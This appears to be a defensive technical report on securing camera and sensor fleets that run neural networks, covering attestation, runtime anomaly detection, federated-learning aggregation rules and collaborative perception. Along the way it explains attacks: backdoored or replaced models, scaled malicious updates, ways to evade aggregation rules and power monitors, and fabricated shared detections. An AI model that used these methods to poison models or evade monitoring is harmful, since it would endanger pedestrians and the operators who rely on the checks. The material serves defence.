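With random measurements once an hour on average, the chance of catching a ten-minute intrusion is 1 − e^(−1/6), or about 15%. Raising this to 95% takes 18 measurements an hour. At 0.2 seconds each, these measurements use 0.1% of the crossing camera's time, and at 40 bytes per record, a day's results take up about 17 KB. A tiny sensor that needs several seconds per measurement might not be able to run them this often.

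Malware is also easier to catch when it spreads across a fleet. If it spends ten minutes on each of 20 cameras, and each camera takes measurements at random times, once an hour on average, the chance of catching it at least once is about 96%. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to limit the attack to a few cameras.

RATA instead records whether program memory has changed since the last check, so it can reveal malware that came and went in between. As De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues explain in their 2024 overview, one version needs no clock. If malware comes and goes at 14:20, the chip stores the challenge from the 15:00 check in a protected place, and the reply shows that something changed after the previous check. If nothing has changed, the device can attest to that short record instead of measuring all its program memory again. On an 8 MHz chip with 8 KB of program memory, this cut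 the time from one second to about 50 milliseconds. However, RATA needs extra circuitry and doesn't detect an attack that alters only working data.

### Checking many devices together

Checking 10,000 cameras every hour takes fewer than three checks a second, so the city's server can check each camera separately. Separate checks are harder with hundreds of battery-powered sensors that relay each other's messages over weak radio links. Collective attestation combines the sensors' reports as they are relayed.

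SEDA started research on checking groups of devices together in 2015. Its devices form a tree, and each one checks those directly below it and reports upward how many passed. The verifier receives one short report, but if the total is too low, the report doesn't show which device failed. CoRA, from 2020, starts with a yes-or-no answer for the whole group and identifies individual devices only if the answer is no.

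Ahmadi and colleagues reviewed 40 collective protocols and found weaknesses that a buyer could ask about. In SIMPLE+, all devices share the same two secret keys with the verifier, so someone who takes apart one sensor can impersonate the entire group. Twenty-seven of the protocols have no protection against physical attacks. Several only partly defend against replayed messages. ESDRA and HEALED, for instance, protect replies but not requests, so an attacker could resend an old request to keep a sensor busy and drain its battery.

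Malware that moves between devices is harder to catch. If a protocol measures sensor A at 14:00 and sensor B at 14:05, malware can be on B at 14:00 and on A at 14:05, and both sensors will pass. To prevent this, a protocol must show that all the devices were intact at the same moment. Only five of the 40 protocols aim for this, which usually requires closely synchronised clocks or special hardware.

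The security claims for most of the protocols rest on informal arguments or proof sketches. Ahmadi and colleagues tested SIMPLE+ with Tamarin, a program that analyses security protocols, for two devices and up to two rounds. When they assumed that malware can't erase itself, a "healthy" result was reliable but an "unhealthy" one was not. SIMPLE+ counts an unresponsive device as unhealthy, so an attacker who blocks its messages can make an intact sensor look compromised. If the city disconnects a camera from the traffic light after every missed check, an attacker can force a disconnection in the same way, so the city needs a fallback that is safe to use often.

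Some protocols treat a device's long absence from the network as a sign of physical attack. In one called DARPA, devices regularly confirm that they are online, and any device that is absent long enough to have been physically attacked counts as compromised. That limit is difficult to choose for street cameras, because Ledger Donjon needed about an hour to load altered firmware onto a security chip, and a power cut can easily last longer. A reasonable compromise is to inspect any camera that goes offline for an hour while its neighbours still have power.

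### Genuine software, wrong answer

Suppose camera 17 passes attestation and sends a valid proof of execution with the answer "nobody on the crossing". The city then has good evidence that the genuine program read the sensor and ran the genuine network. But if a pedestrian in adversarial clothes is on the crossing, the answer is wrong even though the proof is valid. A backdoored model also passes attestation if the maker signed it, because the backdoored file is then the reference.

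Attestation can still help staff find the cause of a fault. When an alarm suggests that a camera is missing pedestrians, the server can request an immediate check. If the check fails, staff should treat the camera as compromised. If it passes, they have less reason to suspect altered software and should look at the lens, the street and the model's behaviour.

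## Spotting tampering while the device runs

Runtime monitoring records what a device does as it works and raises an alarm when the records stop looking normal. It can catch hijacked software, and also problems that leave the software unchanged, such as a cracked camera lens. An alarm can also prompt an extra attestation check, which nobody would request for a device that seemed normal.

### What to record, and who could fake it

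The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends that every device record at least its logins, resource use, connection problems and errors. It also recommends recording the number of inferences the model makes, their confidence and delay, and the decisions that followed. Organisations with security staff should also collect firmware and model hashes, attestation results and sensor health. The device should sign these records and store them during network outages to avoid gaps.

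An intruder who controls the camera can falsify much of this.

| Signal | What it can reveal | Can the intruder falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Running programs and memory use | Software that doesn't belong there | Yes, unless the root of trust takes the measurement |
| Network traffic | Contact with a new address, or a flood aimed at somebody else | Yes in the camera's own log, no in the log of a separate router |
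| Inference rate and delay | Skipped frames, or another program using the processor | Yes, though the server can time some replies itself |
| Confidence and share of "person" outputs | An altered model, deceptive inputs or a dirty lens | Yes, but the traffic controller can count the requests it receives |
| Power use | Extra computation | Not the readings of an external meter, though malware can change how much power the camera uses |
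| Sensor health | A covered, moved or failing lens | Yes, for example by replaying old images |

The city should therefore use at least one signal from outside the camera besides the traffic controller's log. The router is the obvious source because it is already installed.

The guidance separates serious events, such as a failed integrity check, from minor oddities that staff can review later. It suggests that small organisations start with alarms for new outbound connections, processor spikes, bursts of errors, and changes in a version or hash. It suggests that larger ones add rules for shifts in the model's outputs, unusual network protocols, and sudden changes in inference rate. For the crossing camera, the rule about new connections probably gives the most benefit for the effort, since the camera has legitimate reasons to contact only a few servers. The guidance gives no numerical thresholds,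 so the operator has to choose them.

### Adding up small shortfalls

If an intruder makes the camera ignore one pedestrian in ten, no single day will look alarming. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until chance is no longer a plausible explanation. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, give its update rule:

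S_k = max(0, S_{k−1} + z_k − b)

z_k measures how far reading k is from the expected value, and b is a fixed allowance subtracted at each step. When S exceeds a threshold τ, the test raises an alarm and resets S to zero. Murguia and Ruths use a squared deviation for z, scaled so that its average during normal operation equals the number of sensors. b has to be larger than that average, or S grows even during normal operation and causes false alarms whatever the threshold.

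The city is mainly worried about missing requests, so z can be the day's shortfall in standard deviations. Suppose camera 17 normally requests extra time 200 times a day, with a standard deviation of 20, and the city sets b = 0.5 and τ = 5.

| Day | Requests | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 190 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 160 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 210 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 150 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
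| 6 | 155 | 2.25 | 5.25 (alarm) |

If daily counts follow a bell curve, a standard approximation gives one false alarm per camera about every 940 days (close to 0.1% a day). A lasting drop of 20 requests a day sets off the alarm after about ten days on average. Testing each day separately, with the same false alarm rate, would take about 52 days. Lowering τ to 2.85 cuts the average delay to six days, but each camera then produces a false alarm every 100 days. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) treats this trade-off between delay and false alarms as the main decision in setting such a detector.

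Murguia and Ruths also use a simulated chemical reactor to examine how much harm an attacker can do while staying just below the threshold. The same calculation works for the camera if the attacker can control the daily count exactly. The attacker could suppress 61 requests every day under the separate-day test, or 1,830 over 30 days. CUSUM would limit them to 110 on the first day and 10 on each later day, or 400 over the same period. The attacker could also hide the shortfall by sending false requests at night, when nobody is crossing, so the city should keep a separate count for each part of the day.

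### Test images with known answers

The server can also send the camera an image for which it already knows the genuine network's output. Ordinary photographs are inefficient for this, because an altered network still gets most of them right. He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, search for images whose outputs depend as strongly as possible on the weights. For a network f with weights W and an image x, they maximise

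‖∂f(W, x)/∂W‖²,

which adds up the squares of how fast each output changes as each weight changes. They start from a natural photograph, adjust its pixels step by step to increase this number, and stop before the picture looks strange. A neuron that outputs zero hides changes to the weights it feeds into, so they pick a set of images that together activate as many neurons as possible.

In tests that checked only the label the network reported, two sensitive images exposed a backdoor in a face recognition network 99.8% of the time. For a traffic sign network that somebody had altered to misread stop signs, two sensitive images almost always revealed the change, while two ordinary images did so 10.6% of the time. Reducing a network's weights from 32 bits to eight was harder to detect, and it took six sensitive images to reveal that change 99.5% of the time.

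He et al. report no false alarms, because an unaltered network always gives the same output for the same image. This should also hold for the camera's integer arithmetic, but the maker should check it whenever the runtime or accelerator changes. A legitimate update looks like tampering, so every release needs a new set of images.

There are simpler ways to find sensitive images. *TamperNN* (2019) describes changing every weight by a tiny random amount and keeping the photographs whose label changes. *PublicCheck* (2022) generates new images near the point where the network's answer changes, and reports that five of them detected every compressed model in its tests.

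All of these methods fail if the attacker can recognise the test images, because the attacker can then use a copy of the original network to answer the tests and run the altered network on everything else. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) proves that the test images' sensitivity to tampering makes them recognisable. Suppose the probability that tampering changes an image's label is Δ higher for test images than for ordinary ones. Someone can then tell the two kinds apart with an accuracy of at least (1 + Δ)/2, counting both kinds equally. The most sensitive of the five methods studied had an average Δ of 0.42, which gives an accuracy of at least 71%.

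Real detectors did much better than this minimum. When the attacker knew which method the owner was using, Hoque and colleagues' detectors recognised 96% to 100% of that method's test images from a single run of the network. The team then calculated how many queries the owner would need for a 95% chance of seeing ten changed labels. The owner would need 221 queries with ordinary photographs, but at least 2,589 with the sensitive images, and more than 700,000 for one method. In the attacker's worst case, with a detector trained on the wrong method, 66 sensitive images were enough.

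These experiments concern cloud services, where the attacker has plenty of computing power. An intruder on the camera would need room for a second 4 MB network and time to inspect every frame. However, malware that controls the whole camera can identify a test image without inspecting it, because test images arrive over the network and street images come from the sensor. The method is therefore better suited to detecting damage from a laser or induced memory errors, when there may be no malware on the camera to recognise the test.

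Ordinary photographs are a reasonable alternative for the crossing camera. If one changed answer is enough to raise an alarm, about 40 photographs give a 95% chance of finding a change, and the camera can process them in four seconds. This estimate assumes that 7% of ordinary images change label, the average across 270 altered networks in experiments by Hoque and colleagues. A backdoor that reacts only to a yellow sticker might not change any of the 40 answers.

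### Learning normal traffic and power use

A small trained model can monitor many features at once. Ieropoulos, Anthi and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering IoT Security*, put one on an ESP32, a cheap Wi-Fi microcontroller common in smart plugs and bulbs. The device sent sensor readings to a server for 24 hours while a script launched attacks at random times, including traffic floods and message interception. They labelled the traffic, removed addresses and timestamps so that the model wouldn't just memorise their network, and trained two detectors.

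The neural network took up 26 KB and scored 96% on F1, a measure that combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct. A decision tree scored 99% but was about ten times larger. The board normally drew 0.355 watts. It drew 0.630 watts when it ran a simple filter for malformed packets, and 0.930 watts when it also ran the neural network. During a flood of network traffic, the detector used so much processor time that the device stopped sending its readings. Moving the detector to the chip's second core fixed this, but many microcontrollers have only one core.

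They don't give a false-alarm rate, and F1 alone isn't enough to calculate one. Suppose a detector catches 96% of malicious packets and 96% of its alarms are correct. If 1,000 packets out of 100,000 are malicious, it wrongly flags 40 of the 99,000 harmless ones, or 0.04%. That rate rises to 4% if half the packets are malicious. Even at 0.04%, a camera that handles 100,000 packets a day would produce 40 false alarms daily, unless the software requires several suspicious packets before it alerts anyone.

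A detector's energy use depends mostly on how often it runs. *RepTC* (2026) reports that a microcontroller uses between 0.5 and 1.4 millijoules to classify one network session. At 1 millijoule each, 10,000 sessions a day would use 10 joules, while the extra 0.575 watts on the ESP32 would use almost 50,000 joules if the detector ran all day. The comparison favors *RepTC* because its figure covers only the inference and leaves out preparing the data. *Anomaly Detection on Resource-Constrained Devices with Reservoir Computing* (2026) also leaves out that step, and estimates energy from the chip's datasheet. A buyer with battery-powered sensors should ask for a measurement that covers every step from the raw packet to the alarm.

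Kohli and colleagues point out that traffic models can miss malicious firmware that keeps its network activity normal. Power use may still reveal it. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) describes power and radio emissions as sensors outside the device's software, so malware cannot easily alter their readings. *AdvScan* (2026) uses power traces to look for adversarial inputs and needs no examples of attacks for training.

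A power monitor can be very simple. In *Fully Autonomous Z-Score-Based TinyML Anomaly Detection on Resource-Constrained MCUs* (2026), a microcontroller learns the average and standard deviation of an appliance's power use without an outside computer, then flags readings that are too many standard deviations from the average. But if malware is already running during the learning period, the monitor will treat the malware's power use as normal, so the maker should train the monitor on a device it has just checked.

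Malware can also change its own power use to avoid such monitors. Zargarzadeh and Islam (2026), in *Evasion of IoT Malware Detection via Dummy Code Injection*, did this on smartphones and evaded detection 75.2% of the time on average. Their attacker knew that a power monitor was in use but not how its model worked, which is realistic once a product is on sale.

### Snow or a changed weight

Suppose one January morning camera 17's average confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.70 and its requests fall by half. Snow may be hiding the kerb and making people look different. This would be drift, a change in inputs or accuracy that no attacker caused. Or somebody may have tampered with the weights. The Canadian guidance calls for alarms for both drift and tampering but doesn't explain how to tell them apart. Several checks can help distinguish them.

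| Check | After a snowfall | After a weight change |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast of the raw image | Different from yesterday | As before |
| Cameras nearby | A similar drop | No drop, unless the attacker changed them too |
| Test images from the server | Same answers as before | Some answers may differ |
| Hash of the weights in memory | Matches | Doesn't match |
| Course over time | Fades as the snow melts | Lasts until somebody reloads the model |

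Test images are especially useful because they bypass the lens. If the camera's answer to the same image has changed since yesterday, snow can't be the reason. Unchanged answers are weaker evidence that the camera is intact, so the operator should rely on the weight checksum in that case. All five checks would probably miss a pedestrian in adversarial clothes, since the weights are unaltered and the effect lasts only a few seconds.

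The server should run the checksum and test images even when the weather explains the drop, since they take only seconds. Staff may blame the weather for every alarm in January, so an attacker could wait for snow before tampering with the device.

An attacker can also make changes gradually. If the software recalculates the normal level every day, an attacker who cuts requests by 1% a day halves them in about 70 days. The first day's loss is only two requests, far less than the normal variation. The Canadian guidance similarly warns that subtly biased inputs can gradually skew the estimates of systems that combine uncertain data. The city should therefore also compare each camera with a fixed record from when it was known to be sound, preferably from the same season.

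### Comparing a camera with its neighbours

The Canadian guidance recommends baselines for a whole fleet or class of device as well as for single devices. The city could divide each camera's daily number of requests by the median for 20 similar crossings. If snow cuts requests by 30% everywhere, the ratio stays about the same, but if only camera 17 loses 30%, its ratio falls to 0.7.

This comparison can't detect an attack that affects the whole fleet. If the maker signs a backdoored model and all 10,000 cameras install it, their behavior will still match. An attacker who controls 11 of the 20 cameras in a group can also make the nine uncompromised ones look abnormal. The fixed record helps in both cases, provided the attack changes how often cameras request time on ordinary days.

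Healthy cameras can stand out too. A crossing outside a school will be quiet during the holidays, and roadworks can empty one street while filling the next. On a typical day in a fleet of 10,000, the most unusual healthy camera will be nearly four standard deviations from the average by chance alone. A threshold that seems strict for one camera may therefore flag healthy cameras when applied to the whole fleet.

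### Five compromised cameras among 10,000

Suppose 5 of the 10,000 cameras are compromised, and a detector catches 99% of compromised cameras but raises a false alarm on 0.1% of healthy ones each day. It produces about 10 false alarms (9,995 × 0.001) and about 5 true ones (5 × 0.99), so only about a third of the alarms are genuine. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, there are about 100 false alarms and 5 true ones.

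Now suppose every alarm leads to an independent second check that catches 95% of compromised cameras and wrongly fails 1% of healthy ones.

| False alarms on healthy cameras | After the detector: false / true | Genuine | After the second check: false / true | Genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a day | 10 / 4.95 | 33% | 0.1 / 4.7 | 98% |
| 1% a day | 100 / 4.95 | 5% | 1 / 4.7 | 82% |

These figures are for a day when five cameras are compromised, but the false alarms continue after staff repair those cameras. If those five are the only break-ins of the year, the detector produces about 3,650 false alarms at the 0.1% rate, or 730 for each compromised camera. Staff who have investigated hundreds of false alarms will probably not investigate the next one carefully.

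The second check has to go wrong for different reasons than the first. Attestation is a good choice because snow doesn't affect it. A test of the network's confidence would be a poor choice because the same snow would cause errors in both checks. If half of the 1% detector's false alarms also failed the second test, 50 a day would remain instead of one.

The city can use a more sensitive detector if the second check is automatic and needs few resources. Lowering the CUSUM threshold from 5 to 2.85 raises the number of false alarms across the fleet from about 11 to 100 a day, but the server can attest 100 cameras without help from staff. After attestation, staff would see about one false alarm a day, and the drop of 20 requests would trigger a check four days sooner. Automatic isolation should normally wait for the second result.

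### Which published rates apply on the street

Memory, speed and energy figures should carry over to other devices with the same chip and software, as long as the measurements included data preparation. Results for secret test images also carry over fairly well, because a maker can alter copies of its own network and count how many of the changes the images reveal. That count assumes nobody on the device is filtering the tests.

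Detection rates for traffic and power models are much less likely to apply. Ieropoulos and colleagues used one day of data from one small network, and call their work a feasibility study. The power monitor was tried on 14 days of data from a single appliance, and Swarm-Net's near-perfect rates also come from small test groups. *Are Trees Really Green?* (2025) reports similar limits. It used a single dataset, in which port scans (searches for a machine's open ports) looked much like legitimate traffic, and it did not run the finished detectors on a small device. In such experiments the attacks are usually known in advance and the normal traffic is simple. A street cabinet also has contractor logins, power cuts and software updates, any of which can look like an attack.

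Showing that a detector has a low false-alarm rate takes many days of data from healthy cameras. If a detector raises no false alarms in n independent camera-days, its true daily rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Fourteen days without a false alarm on one appliance are therefore compatible with a rate of nearly 20% a day. Supporting a claim of 0.1% a day takes about 3,000 camera-days without a false alarm, such as 30 days on 100 cameras. The city can collect this data in a trial period when nobody acts on the detector's alarms. Cameras in the same snowstorm are not independent, so the trial should cover several months, including part of a winter.

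## Protecting devices that learn or perceive together

A hijacked crossing camera that runs a trained neural network by itself can mislead only its own traffic light. It can do more damage if other devices rely on what it sends. In joint training, one hijacked camera can change the network that all the others will run. In shared perception, where devices exchange what they see, it can report a person who isn't there or, in some designs, hide a real person from the other devices. In a split model, where several machines each compute part of one network, any hijacked machine can alter the result it passes on. Authentication doesn't stop these attacks, because the hijacked device still has valid keys.

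### Ten updates and an average

In federated learning, the server sends the current model to a selection of devices. Each device trains the model on its own data and returns an update, which is the difference between its new weights and the old ones. Most systems combine the updates by federated averaging. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, give the formula as

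G_t = G_{t−1} + Σ w_i Δ_i

where G_t is the shared model after round t, Δ_i is the update from device i, and w_i is that device's share of the round's training data.

Suppose ten cameras with equal amounts of data each send an update for the same weight. Nine send 0.1 and the tenth sends 10. The average is (9 × 0.1 + 10)/10 = 1.09, so the tenth camera has made the change almost eleven times as large as the 0.1 the others sent.

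The tenth camera can also choose the exact result. To raise the weight by 1, it sends 10 × 1 − 0.9 = 9.1. More generally, if n devices have equal weight, an attacker can replace the shared model G with a model X by sending n(X − G) minus the sum of the other devices' updates. The attacker can't see those updates but can leave them out with little effect late in training, when they are usually small. If the attacker does this for all four million weights, every camera receives the attacker's network in the next round. Wingarz and colleagues describe a subtler version that scales up only the part of the update that serves the attacker's goal.

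An attacker can also exploit the share w_i if the server accepts whatever number of images each device reports. In a round with 100 cameras, if 99 report 1,000 images each and the last reports a million, the last camera's share is 91%.

### Median, trimming, clipping and Krum

*GuardFed* (2025) cites a proof that no linear combination of updates can tolerate even one dishonest device. Robust aggregation rules are therefore nonlinear.

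The median rule takes the middle value for each weight separately. For the ten updates above, it gives 0.1. It works as long as fewer than half the devices are compromised, so it tolerates up to four out of ten.

A trimmed mean removes the m largest and m smallest values for each weight and averages the rest. With m = 1, it also gives 0.1. But if two cameras send 10, one of those values remains and the result is 1.34. The operator has to guess m in advance, and m must be less than half the number of devices.

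Norm clipping limits the size of each whole update, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared values. If the size ‖Δ‖ exceeds a limit τ, the server multiplies the update by τ/‖Δ‖. With a limit of 0.2 in the one-weight example, the 10 becomes 0.2 and the average is 0.11. Clipping limits how far each dishonest device can push the model in a round, but small pushes can add up over many rounds. It also doesn't guarantee protection against any particular number of dishonest devices.

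Krum compares whole updates. It adds up the squared distances from each update to its nearest neighbors and keeps only the update with the smallest total. If m of the n devices are compromised, Krum requires n > 2m + 2, so it can tolerate up to three compromised devices out of ten. Multi-Krum repeats the selection to choose c updates and averages them, which requires n − c > 2m + 2. With ten devices, one of them compromised, it can average up to five updates.

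*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared the accuracy of these rules on a photograph recognition task with 1,000 devices. The last column below, taken from that comparison, shows how much each rule reduces accuracy when nobody attacks.

| Rule | Result for the ten updates | Dishonest devices tolerated out of ten | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
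| Average | 1.09 | 0 | 86.6% |
| Median | 0.1 | 4 | 84.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.1 (m = 1) | m, up to 4 | 86.6% |
| Norm clipping | 0.11 (τ = 0.2) | No fixed number | 86.6% |
| Krum | 0.1 | 3 | 46.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.1 (c = 5) | 1 if c = 5 | 86.2% |

Krum scores so badly because it uses only one device's update per round. Norm clipping seems the best first choice, since it doesn't reduce accuracy here and needs very little computation.

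### How attackers get around the rules

Even when a median tolerates four dishonest devices, they can still shift the result. Suppose six honest cameras send 0.05, 0.07, 0.09, 0.11, 0.13 and 0.15 for one weight. Their median is 0.10. If four dishonest cameras send 10, the median of all ten is 0.14. That value is within the honest range, but the attacker can shift every weight in the network this way, each in the most harmful direction.

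Some attacks deliberately craft harmful updates that the server's rule will accept. Little Is Enough, described by Shejwalkar and colleagues, takes the average of the honest updates available to the attacker and adds a small multiple of their standard deviation to each weight. A stronger attack searches for the largest change that the rule will still accept. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested seven rules on simulated groups of water plants, mostly with three dishonest plants out of ten. The dishonest plants trained on invented sensor readings, and four of the rules accepted between 73% and 100% of the resulting updates.

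A robust rule such as the median can also discard updates from honest devices with unusual data. Suppose two of ten cameras are near a hospital, and training on their images produces a change of 0.9 in a weight that helps detect wheelchairs, while the other eight cameras send 0. The average is 0.18, but the median is 0, so the shared network learns nothing from the hospital cameras, even though their rare cases may be the ones the city most wants it to learn. The operator should measure accuracy for wheelchair users separately before and after adopting a robust rule.

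False identities defeat any rule that relies on an honest majority. If the owner of the tenth camera can register nine more that don't exist, ten of the 19 updates are dishonest and the median is 10. One defence, FoolsGold, reduces the weight of devices whose updates remain suspiciously similar over many rounds, but Nijsse and colleagues found that it fully accepted an attack optimised to evade it. Preventing false identities is safer. If each camera's key comes from the factory and the server accepts only registered keys, an attacker needs a real camera for each false identity.

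### How many devices an attacker can hijack

Attack research often assumes that the attacker controls 20% to 50% of the devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider this unrealistic. For a phone keyboard with a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones. They think an attacker who can only feed false training data to devices might reach 0.1% of devices, and one who breaks into devices and alters their model updates might reach 0.01%. The table shows the accuracy of plain averaging at those levels.

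| Task | No attack | False data on 0.1% of devices | Altered updates from 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Photographs | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

They conclude that federated learning is highly robust in practice, even with plain averaging. The false-data results support this, but the last column is less reassuring, because 0.01% of the crossing fleet is one camera and losing nine or ten points of accuracy would be serious. Their case for simple defences is stronger. With robust rules, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings, even when 1% of devices were dishonest. Limiting how much data each device could contribute was also highly effective against false data. But they tested only attacks that reduce overall accuracy, so their results are weak evidence about backdoors.

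In 2026, Chen and colleagues tested backdoor attacks on federated learning with 100 devices that varied in speed, data and connection quality. Each round, the server picked ten devices at random and combined their updates by plain averaging. Many attacks became unreliable under these conditions, and some reduced ordinary accuracy so much that an operator would notice. Several still worked well on photographs and text. The study also lists 14 platforms for running or simulating federated learning. All offer plain averaging, but only three list a robust aggregation rule.

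Random selection gives limited protection. If the server picks 100 of the 10,000 crossing cameras each round, a single hijacked camera has a 99% chance of being picked at least once in 500 rounds. It has about a 10% chance of being picked in the last ten rounds, when the model has the least time to recover. That is too high if one scaled update can replace the model, so the server should at least clip updates.

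*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) disputes another part of the realism argument, the difficulty of coordinating thousands of hijacked devices. In its attack, the hijacked devices don't need to communicate with each other. Each one calculates an honest update, uses past versions of the shared model to estimate how large a harmful change it can make, and adds that change. The paper reports that this got past eight defences on six datasets. The attacker still has to hijack many devices, and the paper puts the usual requirement at around 20%.

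The dispute therefore depends largely on whether devices fail separately or together. Phones come from many makers, but the crossing cameras all run the same firmware. One server flaw exposed nearly 7,000 DJI vacuums at once. For this fleet, 0.01% is a sensible estimate for a thief with a ladder but much too low for a remote attacker with a working exploit. An attacker who controls 2,000 cameras doesn't need poisoning to stop them from requesting time. But poisoning would extend the damage to the other 8,000 and could remain in the shared network after the city had repaired the hijacked cameras.

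### Updates that the server can't see

Federated learning keeps the images on the cameras, but the updates can still reveal them. Wingarz and colleagues explain that an attacker who sees an update can adjust an invented image until it would produce the same update, in some cases recovering the original almost pixel for pixel. Secure aggregation prevents this by revealing only the sum of the updates to the server. For example, if two cameras have updates of 0.1 and 0.3, they can agree on a random mask of 7. The first adds the mask and sends 7.1, and the second subtracts it and sends −6.7. The server adds these to get 0.4 but cannot recover either update.

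The same mask also hides an update of 10. A server that sees only the sum can't calculate a median, clip one device's update or run Krum. According to *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026), secure aggregation protects only confidentiality.

One solution uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a device prove a statement about a number without revealing it. The camera can prove the size of its update is below τ, which gives much the same protection as norm clipping. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) does this with three exchanges of messages per training round. An earlier system, ACORN-robust, needs 9 to 13 exchanges for 1,000 devices, and the server has to wait for slow devices in each one, though Armadillo takes about 1.6 times as much computation on each device. Some other systems stop the round when they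 detect cheating, so one dishonest camera could block training indefinitely.

These proofs limit the size of an update but not its direction, so a dishonest camera can still push the model the wrong way by the permitted amount. Armadillo also assumes the server follows the protocol, and its tests allow for at most 5% dishonest devices. *SLVR* (2025) aims to go beyond size limits by checking updates against other participants' private data without revealing that data.

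*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) has devices test the combined model on their own data and report how large its errors are. The server uses these reports to adjust the devices' reputations and picks those with the best reputations to train next. Because the server doesn't inspect updates, the method works with secure aggregation. However, a dishonest device could lie in its report or behave well until its reputation was high. A backdoor might also leave the reported errors unchanged.

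Nijsse and colleagues instead check the training data from water plants, where physical laws relate the sensor readings to one another. If a tank has a floor area of 10 square metres and gains 0.02 cubic metres of water a second, its level should rise by 1 cm in five seconds. A plant has to prove that its readings obey a set of such rules without revealing the readings. The check accepted all 25 sets of honest data. When an attacker adjusted recorded attack data to obey the rules, the check reduced the damage to the shared model's detection of the targeted attacks by 78% (95% confidence interval 57% to 97%).

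The rules can cover only what the plant's sensors measure. A plant could also submit genuine data for the check and then train on different data. Proving the whole training process would prevent this, but Nijsse and colleagues think it would take too much computation. The check suits pump sensors better than cameras, since street images don't follow such simple equations.

The city may be able to avoid this conflict for the crossing fleet. If it owns all the cameras, it can run the server itself, inspect individual updates, delete them after a set period and give the maker only the combined model. Home cameras with 10,000 different owners would need secure aggregation with size proofs.

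### Cars that aren't there

Vehicles can see around obstacles by sharing what their sensors detect. They can exchange raw LiDAR points, features (the numbers a network calculates partway through), or the final boxes around detected objects. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) tested what one vehicle could do by sending false data of each kind. The tests used 300 simulated traffic scenes for adding a fake vehicle and 300 for erasing a real one, with three to five connected vehicles in each scene.

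| What the vehicles share | False vehicle appeared | Real vehicle disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Raw LiDAR points | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Features | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Finished boxes | 98.7% | 0.3% |

Attempts to hide a vehicle almost never worked when the cars shared finished bounding boxes, because any honest car that saw the hidden vehicle still reported it. The researchers also recorded data from three cars on a test track and replayed the attacks through Baidu's driving software. In one scene, a fake vehicle made the software stop the car. In another, the attack hid an approaching vehicle and the software reported a collision.

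Their defence makes each vehicle share a map that marks every area as free, occupied or unknown. The receiving vehicle looks for places marked as free on one map and occupied on another, then merges the maps and compares the result with the detected objects. A false car in an area that an honest vehicle sees as free causes an alarm. The abstract reports that this detects 91.5% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 3%, but the table's detailed results for the attacks are lower, at 81% to 84%. The defence works less well for people, detecting 78% of false pedestrians and 38% of missing ones, with false-positive rates of about 14% (the paper gives these rates in the wrong order). It also needs at least one honest vehicle to see the place in question.

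An attacker can avoid the map check by slightly shifting a real car's apparent position instead of inventing a car. A false car four metres long and two metres wide creates a conflict of eight square metres, while shifting a real car of that size one metre forward creates a conflict of two square metres. The alarm threshold is about 2.7. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) shifted cars by up to half a metre per frame, so that a car staying in its lane seemed to be moving into the victim's path. This caused unnecessary braking in 75% of cases in simulated driving, and existing defences detected fewer than 13% of the attacks.

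They also propose a check that examines only the objects near enough to affect driving. It detected 58% to 84% of attacks with a 5% false-positive rate. If that rate applies to each frame, a car that receives ten frames a second would get a false alarm every two seconds on average, so it would have to wait for several alarms in a row before acting.

The crossing cameras can apply the lesson about finished boxes by sharing only whether they see a person. Suppose four cameras watch the same junction, and the light stays green if at least two report a person. One dishonest camera then can't invent a pedestrian, and hiding one takes three dishonest cameras. But if a parked van blocks the view of two cameras, a single dishonest camera among the other two can hide a pedestrian. The city may therefore prefer to extend the light whenever any camera reports a person, for the same reason that it would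 let either a camera or a radar request more time.

### One model on two machines

A neural network too large for the camera can run partly on a computer in the roadside cabinet. The camera runs the first layers and sends the intermediate results to that computer, which runs the rest. A message authentication code on each message stops a third party from altering it without detection, but it does not stop a hijacked cabinet computer that has the key.

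The camera can check the cabinet's linear layers without repeating all the work, using a standard method called Freivalds' check. Suppose a layer multiplies the input x = (4, 5) by the weights W, whose rows are (2, 1) and (0, 3). The correct output is y = (13, 15). In advance, the camera's maker picks secret random numbers r = (3, 2) and combines the rows with them to get s = 3 × (2, 1) + 2 × (0, 3) = (6, 9). The camera then calculates

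s · x = 6 × 4 + 9 × 5 = 69 and r · y = 3 × 13 + 2 × 15 = 69.

If the cabinet returns (13, 16) instead, the second sum is 71 and the check fails. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full calculation takes a million multiplications and the check takes 2,000. If r consists of large random numbers and the arithmetic is exact, as it is in an eight-bit network, a wrong answer has almost no chance of passing. The drawbacks are that the cabinet has to return the output of every linear layer, and the camera has to do the non-linear steps itself.

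| Method | What it detects | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Freivalds' check | Nearly any wrong output from a linear layer | About 0.2% of the multiplications for the layer above, plus more network traffic |
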